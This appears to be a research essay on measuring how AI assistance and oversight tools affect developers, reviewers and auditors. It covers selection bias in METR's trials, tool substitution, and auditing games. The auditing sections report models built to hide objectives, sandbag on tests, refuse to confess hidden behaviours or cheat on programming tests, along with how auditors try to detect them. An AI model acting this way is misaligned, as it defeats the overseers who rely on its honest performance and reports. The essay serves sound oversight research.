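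Almog's field experiment comes closest to professional oversight, since its participants did paid annotation work and cared about being rehired. But the AI was more accurate than any of them working alone, and all of them improved with its help. A tool may make some expert overseers worse, as it does type C reviewers in the running example. Discouraging its use could then improve some results by accident. Image concerns could also push reviewers toward the tool in a company that promotes AI, where avoiding it may look old-fashioned.

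Experts have had more practice than people who talk to a chatbot for three minutes, so they may know better where a tool helps them. But to learn this, they need to find out which errors they missed, and in oversight often nobody knows. Experts can also choose tools for practical reasons, as some of the German radiologists did when they changed viewers because one had better zoom.

A direct test would use the same kind of lottery with professional reviewers. Researchers would ask them before each case whether they want the critique model, and measure how many planted errors they catch. They could then tell a random half of the reviewers which errors they had missed, to test whether feedback helps them choose better.

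## What happens when people refuse to be studied without the tool?

A randomized study compares only the overseers who agree to take part, and only on the work they bring to it. If the overseers who value a tool most refuse to take part because they might have to work without it, researchers can misestimate the tool's effect for overseers in general, even with perfect randomization.

In the running example, the tool adds 8.5 points on average. Suppose type B reviewers, who gain 25 points, refuse to join. The researchers randomize the type A and type C reviewers who remain and find an effect of (0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.7 = 1.4 points. If type C reviewers refuse instead, because they wrongly believe that they need the tool, the same study finds 16.4 points. Each figure is right for the people in the study, and a larger sample of the same people wouldn't change it. With s as the share of the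 population that takes part,

bias = (1 − s) × (effect in the study − effect among the missing)

The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the missing people gain more or less than the rest. When the most eager reviewers gain most, as in the falling MTE curve, losing the most eager fifth lowers the measured mean gain from 5 points to 2.

### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours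 each.

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%. (This is an effect of access. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used AI for about 84% of the tasks where they had permission.)

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, so the slowdown is out of date. It may not have been typical even then. *Modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that effects vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the study could have found anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase in time.

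### How the second study lost people and tasks

METR started a second study in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results below in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but consider them an unreliable signal of AI's effect on developer productivity.

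| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some developers never joined the study, and more than before told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. If they were right about how much it helped them, their absence makes AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who found working without AI burdensome. The change from +19% to −18% therefore reflects changes in which people and tasks were included, as well as better AI. This applies even to the returning developers, who were ten of the original 16.

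Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they weren't submitting certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Losing such tasks also makes AI look less useful, if the developers are right about how much time it would save. We can't tell how much less, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks.

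Both of these losses happened before the coin flip, so they left the two groups of tasks comparable, but work abandoned after the flip can make the groups differ. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on tasks that turn out to be long, the average time without AI looks too short, and AI looks less helpful than it is. That would happen even if AI had no effect on anyone's speed. Becker and colleagues adjusted for the forecast length of each task in the first trial, but this corrects only for difficulty that developers foresaw. The bias would reverse if developers mostly abandoned short, tedious jobs.

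METR considered unfinished tasks and the difficulty of measuring time less severe problems than the missing developers and withheld tasks. Developers often started an agent on one task and did something unrelated while they waited, which makes it hard to tell how long the first task took.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR infers that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. It argues that people declined to join the study, or withheld tasks from it, when they expected AI to help most. This inference is valid only if AI actually helped more in those cases.

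The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, but less than it may seem. Developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points on average, but they could still have known which tasks AI helped with most. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well. This doesn't show that they could tell where AI would save time, which nobody can check for a single task because each was done only once, either with AI or without it.

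Researchers can check it for groups of tasks by comparing the effect of AI on tasks where developers predicted a large saving with its effect on other tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the independent blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data from the second study to estimate that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 6% overall.

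The difference supports METR's argument, but only weakly. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals. The tool can save an hour only on tasks that would take more than an hour without it, so the two groups of tasks also differ in length.

To estimate how much selection might matter, TFD assumes that half of the developers and half of the tasks are missing, and that the missing ones are near the top of the range in the data. This raises the estimated saving to about 20%. The assumption is deliberately generous, but the true saving could be even higher because the withheld tasks may be unlike any in the study. If a tenth of all tasks went from 20 hours to two, and the rest showed the new developers' 4% saving, the average saving per task would be 12.6%.

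People may also refuse unaided work for reasons other than speed. Some developers in the first trial said that using AI took less effort. If a developer keeps a dull task out of the study because AI saves effort on it, but AI saves no time, leaving the task out either inflates the measured speedup or doesn't change it.

Even if selection only hides gains, the estimated speedup could still be too high by chance, because of which tasks were assigned to which group. For the new developers, the interval would then rule out only an average slowdown of more than 9%. METR is probably right that the true speedup was larger than its figures, given the tasks that developers describe withholding. But "lower bound" is too strong a term, because METR is guessing the direction of the bias.

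### Bounds for missing results

When people abandon work after random assignment, researchers can calculate how much the missing results could matter. Suppose researchers plant one error in each of 200 cases, and reviewers abandon some of the cases they must do without the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Cases finished | 100 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 75 | 56 |

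Among finished cases, reviewers catch 75% of the errors with the tool and 70% without it, a difference of 5 percentage points. Reviewers might have caught every error or none in the 20 abandoned cases, so the rate without the tool across all cases is between 56% and 76%. The tool's effect is therefore between −1 and +19 points, before allowing for chance.

This range narrows if we assume that reviewers would have done no better on the abandoned cases than on the ones they finished. The unaided rate is then at most 70%, so the effect is at least 5 points. The finished cases give this lower bound only under that assumption.

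Completion time is harder to handle because it has no maximum. An abandoned task might have taken three hours or 300. Economists often handle this with Lee bounds, a method that assumes having the tool never causes anyone to abandon a task they would finish without it.

Suppose developers finish all ten tasks in the AI group, taking 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 hours. In the other group, they finish eight of ten tasks, taking 3.5 hours on average. The AI group then includes two tasks that developers would have abandoned without AI, but nobody knows which two. Removing the two longest leaves an average of 2.5 hours, and removing the two shortest leaves 3.5. So AI saves between zero and one hour on average for tasks that developers would finish either way. This method can't estimate the time saved on tasks they would abandon without AI.

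Bounds are much less useful for people and tasks that never entered the lottery, because the results both with and without the tool are missing. If a study finds an effect of 5 points on catch rates but a fifth of cases stayed out, the effect on those cases could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, and the overall effect anywhere from −16 to +24. Researchers also need to know what share of cases is missing. METR could have asked developers to list every task with its two forecasts and mark the tasks they refused to submit. The list would have shown what share of tasks they withheld and how much time they expected to save on them.

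### Ways around the refusals

METR proposed six other ways to study AI's effect on productivity, three of them experiments. The first experiment is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. This could reduce all three kinds of loss, since a developer who won't give up AI for months may do so for a day if the pay is good. But short trials leave out long projects, and they will cost more as working without AI becomes slower relative to working with it.

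Giving everyone a fixed task stops developers from withholding tasks, although they can still refuse to join. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that also gave people less reason to refuse, because every participant had AI. Participants were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model over another on one task, so it can't replace the comparison with no AI.

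METR's remaining experimental option is to randomize developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. But METR recognizes that someone who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to risk doing all of it that way. The estimate would also be less precise, because people differ widely in speed. Developers would still have to list their tasks before learning their group, or those without AI could pick different work.

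Making unaided work rarer is a simple change that METR's list leaves out. Developers objected to doing half their tasks without AI, but random assignment doesn't require an even split. If only one task in ten has to be done without AI, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as large as with an even split, for the same number of tasks. That may be worth accepting if it brings back the people and tasks that an even split drives away.

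The other options don't require anyone to give up AI. One is to use records of ordinary work. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. The transcripts have the opposite selection problem to the trial, because they leave out tasks that people chose to do without AI. They also include work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. METR therefore treats the figures as a soft upper limit. The true figure may not lie between the trial's result and this one, because the two cover different people and neither limit is firm.

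METR has also studied a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate didn't require any employee to work without AI, but it also had no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

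Questionnaires are easy to run, but their results are again exposed to selection and false beliefs. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and suggests actually taking the tools away with some probability next time. That would give people a reason to answer carefully, but it would also give the keenest users a reason to skip the survey.

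The last option, testing AI agents on tasks by themselves, avoids refusals entirely. But it measures what an agent can do alone, and a person working with the agent may do better or worse.

### A withdrawal that nobody could refuse

Occasionally an outside event takes a tool away from everyone. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used the model in the three days before the ban with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. It measured the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

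Developers could not stay out of this study to protect their access to the model. They could have saved hard tasks until it came back, but Hua found no fall in the number of changes they proposed and no meaningful shift in the type of work. The outcome measure is the study's weak point, because more than 90% of changes were already going through before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who proposed a change had also approved it 95% of the time. The developers also had another capable model throughout, so this study too compares one kind of AI with another.

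### Refusals in oversight studies

Withheld tasks should be a smaller problem in oversight, because an organization usually decides which cases a reviewer gets. The exception is when reviewers pick their own work, as at conferences where they bid for papers. People can still refuse to take part wherever researchers ask for consent, as NeurIPS does from both reviewers and authors.

The argument for a lower bound applies poorly to reviewers, because they can't see the errors they miss. Those who refuse to work without a critique model may well be right that it saves them time or effort, but that is little evidence that it helps them catch more errors. They could be type C reviewers, in which case a study without them would make the tool look better than it is.

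A reviewer who resents working unaided may also approve a case without reading it properly. The data then look complete, but the unaided catch rate falls, so the tool looks better than it would if the reviewer had tried. Abandoning long tasks biases the result in the opposite direction. Logging how long reviewers spend on each case would help reveal these careless approvals.

Because a catch rate has a maximum, oversight researchers can calculate finite worst-case bounds, which they couldn't do for time. To do so they need to know the right answers, which they can arrange by planting errors. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomized study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers, some of them with an AI agent's help. AI made them faster and helped them get past obstacles, but the researchers had no correct reproductions to compare with, so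 they couldn't assess whether people's results were right.

The best time for a trial is before reviewers depend on the tool. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run experiments on AI assistance, and the remedies they collected include phased rollouts. An organization could introduce a critique model to its teams in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Reviewers are more likely to accept a delay than to give up something they already use. The comparison lasts only until the final team gets the tool, and it works only if the waiting teams don't turn to a public chatbot.

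## What changes when overseers choose among several oversight or interpretability tools?

When overseers can choose among several tools, the effect of one tool depends on what they would otherwise have used. A new tool may replace one that was nearly as good, or it may help someone who was using no tool. A trial that records only who uses the new tool averages these different gains.

### One estimate for two kinds of switch

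In a hypothetical study, auditors search AI models for hidden behaviours, and half of them already use a chat-based probe, a program that questions the model automatically. Researchers offer a random half of all the auditors a viewer that displays the model's internal activity.

| Tool used | Not offered the viewer | Offered the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | 0% | 20% |
| Chat-based probe | 50% | 35% |
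| No tool | 50% | 45% |

The viewer attracts 20% of auditors, 15 points from the probe and 5 from no tool. Suppose the auditors who switch from the probe find 2 percentage points more of the hidden behaviours, and those who had no tool find 18 points more. The offer then raises the average by 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.2 points, and dividing by take-up gives a LATE of 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 points. Neither kind of switch produces a gain of 6. In general,

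LATE = s × (gain over the probe) + (1 − s) × (gain over no tool)

where s is the share of the viewer's new users who came from the probe. If the offer moves people only to the viewer, the fall in probe use shows that s is 0.75. But the trial still gives a single result for two unknown gains.

An organization that plans to add the viewer alongside the same probe can use the 6-point figure if the same sort of auditors switch. In other organizations, the figure may be badly wrong. If the probe gives its users 12 points over no tool, the viewer gives those auditors 14. The same viewer and the same auditors would then produce a LATE of 15 in an organization without a probe. A tool's measured effect can therefore shrink over time just because other tools have become more common.

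Randomizing a separate offer for every tool isn't enough to estimate each tool's effect. Kirkeboen, Leuven and Mogstad (2016), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, showed that researchers also need to know people's next-best choice or make strong assumptions, such as that each option has the same effect on everyone. They studied Norwegian college applicants, who rank the courses they want and get in if their grades exceed a cutoff they can't predict. They compared applicants just above and just below a cutoff, who are nearly alike, and who had the same first and next choices. This let them estimate the effect of, say, studying engineering instead of teaching for people who would do one or the other.

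Before the lottery, researchers could ask each auditor what they would use if they couldn't have the viewer. Analysing the two groups separately would give the gains of 2 and 18. This works only if the answers predict what auditors do and if being offered the viewer never moves anyone between the other options. If the offer reminds an auditor that the probe exists, and they start using the probe instead of nothing, the analysis will count the probe's benefit as the viewer's.

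Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, had no such rankings. They studied Head Start, an American preschool programme that had offered places by lottery. About a third of the children who weren't offered a place went to another preschool. Kline and Walters used the fact that this share varied between families and places. The same idea works for auditors. Suppose 90% of the viewer's new users come from the probe among experienced auditors, and 40% among new ones. The LATEs are then 3.6 and 11.6 points, which gives two equations:

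0.9 × (gain over the probe) + 0.1 × (gain over no tool) = 3.6

0.4 × (gain over the probe) + 0.6 × (gain over no tool) = 11.6

The solution is 2 and 18 again. But the equations assume that experienced and new auditors gain equally from the same switch, which may well be false. Kline and Walters' full model lets gains vary with people's unobserved preferences, but it requires assumptions about the form of that relationship. They concluded that Head Start was about as effective as competing preschools, so its LATE understated its effect on children who would otherwise have stayed at home. They also counted the public money saved when a child left another subsidized preschool. An evaluator of the viewer should likewise count the time that auditors no longer spend on the probe.

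### What the oversight experiments compared

Most experiments on oversight tools have avoided these problems by choosing which help people see. McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors pre-filled AI comments. These contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the AI did by itself. The comparison with contractors working alone estimates the average effect of showing the comments to contractors like these.

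Research on debate usually compares it with consultancy, another form of help in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Because the experimenters chose the format, the result is the average effect of replacing one tool with the other. It doesn't show how much either tool helps compared with working unaided.

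The benefit of an oversight tool can depend on who uses it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges were right 70% of the time after debates and 60% after consultancies. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points, not statistically significant, for sceptics. If judges could choose their format, the measured benefit of offering debate would depend on which judges chose it.

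The largest recent human study also assigned formats to participants rather than letting them choose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among those who read a consultancy.

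The gain from debate is less certain than it appears from the before-and-after figures. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by about 9 points if the debates had just confused people into guessing. Comparing the two groups' final answers avoids this problem and also gives a difference of about 9 points. But the margin of error is about 15 points, based on group sizes of about 92 and 80 inferred from the percentages.

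Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because real AI systems are right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues therefore compared their protocols with a model that gives its own best answer. In their first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, using a chatbot that got three of the four right when asked directly. A random half could also choose to read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The study randomized the offer of a second tool to people who already had one, so it estimates an ITT effect.

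People with the arguments were right 73% of the time and those without them 69%, but the difference was not significant. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after people talked to the chatbot, but the chatbot alone would have scored 75%. The arguments seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Their second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. A random half also got a list of AI-written research questions and were told to follow any that seemed useful, so using the list was again optional. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. In the first wave of participants, the list made people significantly less accurate (72% against 74%). Experts judged only about 40% of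 the suggested questions likely to be productive, so following them may have used up time. The study can't show whether ignoring the list was better than following it, because participants chose which to do.

Another ten people worked without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign this group at random, and with only ten people, who varied widely, the average is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The result doesn't show that GPT-4's answers were useless, but it is a reason to include a randomized group without AI next time.

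In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants had to try to use the model but could decide how much. The design, called sandwiching, places a model between non-experts, who know less than it does about the task, and experts or an answer key used to mark the results. Participants' accuracy was 57% alone and 75% with the model on exam questions, and 49% and 77% on timed reading questions. Everyone did the assisted questions first, so practice would make the benefit look too small. The averages exclude each task's best unassisted participant. If those two people gained nothing from the model, including them would cut the average gains from 18 and 28 points to about 15 and 23.

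Participants chose how much to question the model, which created a selection effect within the experiment. In their reanalysis of the exam questions, Recchia and colleagues found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. People probably sent more messages when a question was hard, so this difference doesn't mean that questioning the model did harm.

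Other studies leave the choice entirely to the overseer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants chose how to check an agent's code. The researchers varied whether the code had a defect and whether anything visibly failed, so they estimated how a visible failure affected oversight, not how any particular check did. Participants often ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem.

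Interpretability tools have had similar trials. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool built on a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Each participant practised with the tool and then had 30 minutes to explore a news classifier however they liked. Such sessions can help improve a tool's design, but they have no comparison group, so they don't estimate the tool's effect.

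### Auditing games

Auditing games come closer to real oversight work, because the auditors choose among several techniques. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the model's objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train AI. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a fourth team that could only exchange messages with the model did not. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

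This shows that skilled people with enough access can uncover such an objective, but it doesn't show which techniques work best. The three teams had both weights and training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. They also chose and combined their own techniques, and a strong team might have succeeded with different ones. Even the value of access is uncertain. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

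In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), three or four auditors at the UK AI Security Institute had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, they classified one model correctly. They then had up to 80 more hours in which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

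Training exposed an underperforming model that the auditors had missed, and Taylor and colleagues consider it the most effective detection method the team used. But the auditors had already spent weeks of working time studying the models before they applied it, and their overall score improved by only one model. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that one team and so few models can't yield detection rates. Their game improves on that of Marks and colleagues by including innocent models. In the first phase the auditors accused all three of them, an error that a game with only guilty models could not reveal.

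### AI agents as auditors

Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because auditors can't forget the answer once they know it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and each of 13 set-ups gave it at most one other tool. It investigated every model 16 times per set-up, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

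| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, agent writes the prompts | about 35% |
| Text completion, a second AI writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Records of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Text completion means having the model continue raw text instead of replying in a chat, which may reveal things it wouldn't say as an assistant. The tool could surface evidence, but the agent got nothing from it until a second AI wrote varied prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where tools that do well when tested on their own may add little when an agent has to use them.

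The agent often didn't use what it had. It never called the basic version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Each success rate is therefore the effect of an offer, and we can estimate the effect of use by dividing by take-up. The offer of a basic tool of this kind changed the success rate by between −1 and −0.5 points. With take-up of one third, that is −3 to −1.5 points for the runs that used it, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Neglect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, since even the runs that called the tool seem to have gained much less than the 22.5 points that the second version added. (The calculation assumes that an unused tool has no effect, although even an unused tool could distract an agent.)

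Sheshadri and colleagues found evidence of two further causes. One is that using a tool may displace useful work. Agents that read the other program's conversation records questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected the behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37, down from 60. These opposite changes partly cancelled out in the average, as the gains of different switchers do in a LATE.

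The other cause is that agents can see relevant evidence and still fail to work out what it means. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agents responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating. When agents did follow up well, the tools could help a lot. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16, and three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to refine their tools, so the gains might be smaller on new models.

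The ranking of tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With the most resistant models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a dangerous behaviour would arise in practice.

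Agents are good substitutes for people in early tests of tools, because researchers can run thousands of identical investigations and an agent starts each one with no memory of the last. These runs can reveal that a tool's output is too noisy to use, or that a hidden behaviour is too easy to find. Agents can't show how well a person would read a chart or which tools people would choose, since human choices also depend on habit, effort and what a manager might think. The agent in this benchmark was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use tools better.

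Results from Carro and colleagues suggest that people and AI models may respond differently to help. They gave AI judges the same kind of debates as people. When the judges weren't told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges had less to gain than the people because they started with much higher accuracy. But a researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have had no reason to expect debate to help anyone. An organization that uses AI agents as auditors doesn't face this problem, because those agents are the overseers it wants to know about.

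### A tool that comes last looks useless

Auditors usually try one tool and open another only if the first finds nothing, so they use the second tool on the hardest cases. Suppose 100 models have hidden behaviours, 60 easy to expose and 40 hard. Chat exposes all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. A sparse autoencoder exposes 54 easy ones and 10 hard ones.

Suppose auditors examine 100 models, each with one behaviour to find, and use a second tool only when the first fails. If they start with chat, they find 60 behaviours with it, then use the autoencoder on the other 40 models and find ten more. The recorded success rates are 60% for chat and 25% for the autoencoder. If they start with the autoencoder instead, they find 64 behaviours with it, and chat finds six of the remaining 36 (17%). Auditors find 70 behaviours in either order, but whichever tool they use second looks less effective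 because they try it only on models where the first tool failed.

Comparing cases with and without the autoencoder would be even more misleading. The autoencoder helps auditors find ten behaviours they would have missed with chat alone. But it would appear to reduce success by 75 percentage points, because auditors who start with chat succeed in every case where they don't open the autoencoder and in a quarter of those where they do.

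Later tools can also get too much credit, because an auditor may start using the second tool with a good hypothesis from the first and so succeed quickly. In the case of the model biased against regulation, the autoencoder suggested the topic, and the agent then confirmed the bias by chatting. Crediting only the tool that produced the final proof would have given chat all the credit. Researchers can reduce this problem by having auditors write down their hypotheses, and how likely they think each one is, before they open another tool.

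### Randomizing the toolbox

An experiment can account for both substitution and order by randomizing which tools auditors have and letting them choose among those. How the researchers vary the set of tools determines what the experiment measures. The table continues the example of the 100 models, assuming that auditors keep trying tools until they find the behaviour or have used every tool they have.

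| Comparison | Credit to chat | Credit to the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only this tool against no tools | +60 | +64 |
| Both tools against both minus this one | +6 | +10 |
| Average over random toolboxes | +33 | +37 |

An organization that can have only one tool can use the first row to decide which to choose. The AuditBench experiments are similar, except that they test each tool together with chat instead of on its own.

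Removing one tool at a time, as in the second row, shows which tool an organization could drop, but it can seriously understate the value of tools that do the same job. If two viewers would each reveal the same ten extra behaviours, removing either one alone loses none of them, and a careless reader might conclude that the organization can do without both.

In a randomized toolbox, a separate coin flip decides whether each tool is present, so three tools give eight possible toolboxes. Every audit provides information about every tool, so with 400 audits, researchers can compare about 200 that had a given tool with about 200 that didn't. Removing one tool at a time would instead split the audits into four groups, one with all three tools and three with one tool missing, so researchers could compare only 100 with 100. Random toolboxes also let researchers test whether a tool's benefit depends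 on which other tools are available. However, the average in the third row includes toolboxes that an organization might never use, so researchers should also report the results for the realistic ones.

Randomizing the order of the tools, with a fixed time for each, lets evaluators measure how well a tool performs when used first and what it adds when used later. This is the best way to correct for records in which one tool always comes last. But it prevents auditors from choosing where to start, and some of their skill may lie in that choice.

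A tool can also do harm just by being available. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues tested is a small-scale example. On the cases where the AI was least confident, accuracy was 69.3% unaided and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations. When the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdict, accuracy was not significantly better than unaided. An experiment that tested only the full display would have missed the benefit of the search results and quotations.

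A feasible study of auditors might use 24 people, each auditing eight models for two hours. Six of the models would have a hidden behaviour and two would have none, so that false accusations count as errors. Auditors could always chat with the model. Each auditor would work once with each of the eight possible combinations of three other tools, such as a sparse autoencoder, a search of the training data and a program that writes varied prompts. The researchers would randomize the order and which models are paired with which tool combinations. They would not reveal any answers until the end, and would need new hidden behaviours because Sheshadri and colleagues have published theirs.

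Before each audit, the auditor would say which tool they expect to use first and which they would use if that one weren't available. The software would log which tools they open, in what order and for how long. Researchers could then tell which auditors switched from another tool and which would otherwise have used only chat. In some additional audits, the software could randomly assign the tool for the first 20 minutes, to test whether auditors choose the right tool to start with.

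The main study would take 384 hours of auditing, compared with up to 240 for the single team in Taylor and colleagues' final game. For each tool, it would compare 96 audits with the tool and 96 without it. If auditors reach the right verdict about half the time, the margin of error is about 14 points. The study would usually detect a gain of 22.5 points, which is what the improved version of text completion gave the AI agent, but would usually miss a gain of 10 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many audits.

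The margin is twice as large, about 28 points, for estimating whether one tool's benefit depends on having another. Researchers could therefore test the eight toolboxes with AI agents first, then use the human audits for the combinations where tools seem to replace or support each other in the agents' results.

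## Should an overseer's tool be required, optional or withheld?

An organization that knows only a tool's average effect (the ATE) can compare requiring the tool with withholding it, but can't tell whether letting overseers choose would be better than either. In the running example, reviewers catch 67% of the errors when the tool is withheld and 75.5% when it is required. When it is optional, they catch 78.5% if they choose based on their gains from the tool, but only 68% if they choose based on their confidence.

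### Comparing the three policies

Rearranging the formulas for the three-arm experiment, where p is the share of choosers, gives

optional − withheld = p × ATT

required − optional = (1 − p) × ATU

Making a tool optional is better than withholding it when the tool helps, on average, the overseers who choose it (a positive ATT), and better than requiring it when the tool would, on average, harm those who decline it (a negative ATU). In the Mexican pawnshop experiment, borrowers who would have declined instalments saved money when they had to accept them, so requiring instalments cut average costs more than offering them did.

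These comparisons leave out the time and fees involved in using the tool. Suppose these are equivalent to 5 points of catch rate per user. An optional tool then beats a ban only if the ATT is above 5 points, and beats a requirement only if the ATU is below 5 points.

| Policy | Chosen by gains | Chosen by confidence | By gains, after costs | By confidence, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
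| Optional | 78.5 | 68 | 75 | 64.5 |
| Required | 75.5 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |

When reviewers choose by confidence, making the tool optional is now worse than requiring it or withholding it. The tool is worth its cost on average across all reviewers, but those who choose it gain only 1.4 points each, which is less than its cost.

The two formulas assume that choosing has no effect of its own. An organization that has run all three arms can pick a policy without this assumption by comparing the arms' averages. If reviewers work harder when they may choose, a real optional policy would have the same benefit.

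### Letting only some people choose

The same policy needn't apply to everyone. *Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022) develops a method that uses recorded characteristics to decide who must have a treatment, who can't have it and who may choose. It applies the method to a Japanese electricity-saving scheme that, during one week in August 2020, paid households 100 yen for each kilowatt-hour by which they cut their afternoon use below its July level. The researchers randomly assigned 1,486 households to join, 1,577 to stay out and 807 to choose. Only 37.2% of those who could choose joined, although joining couldn't cost them any money.

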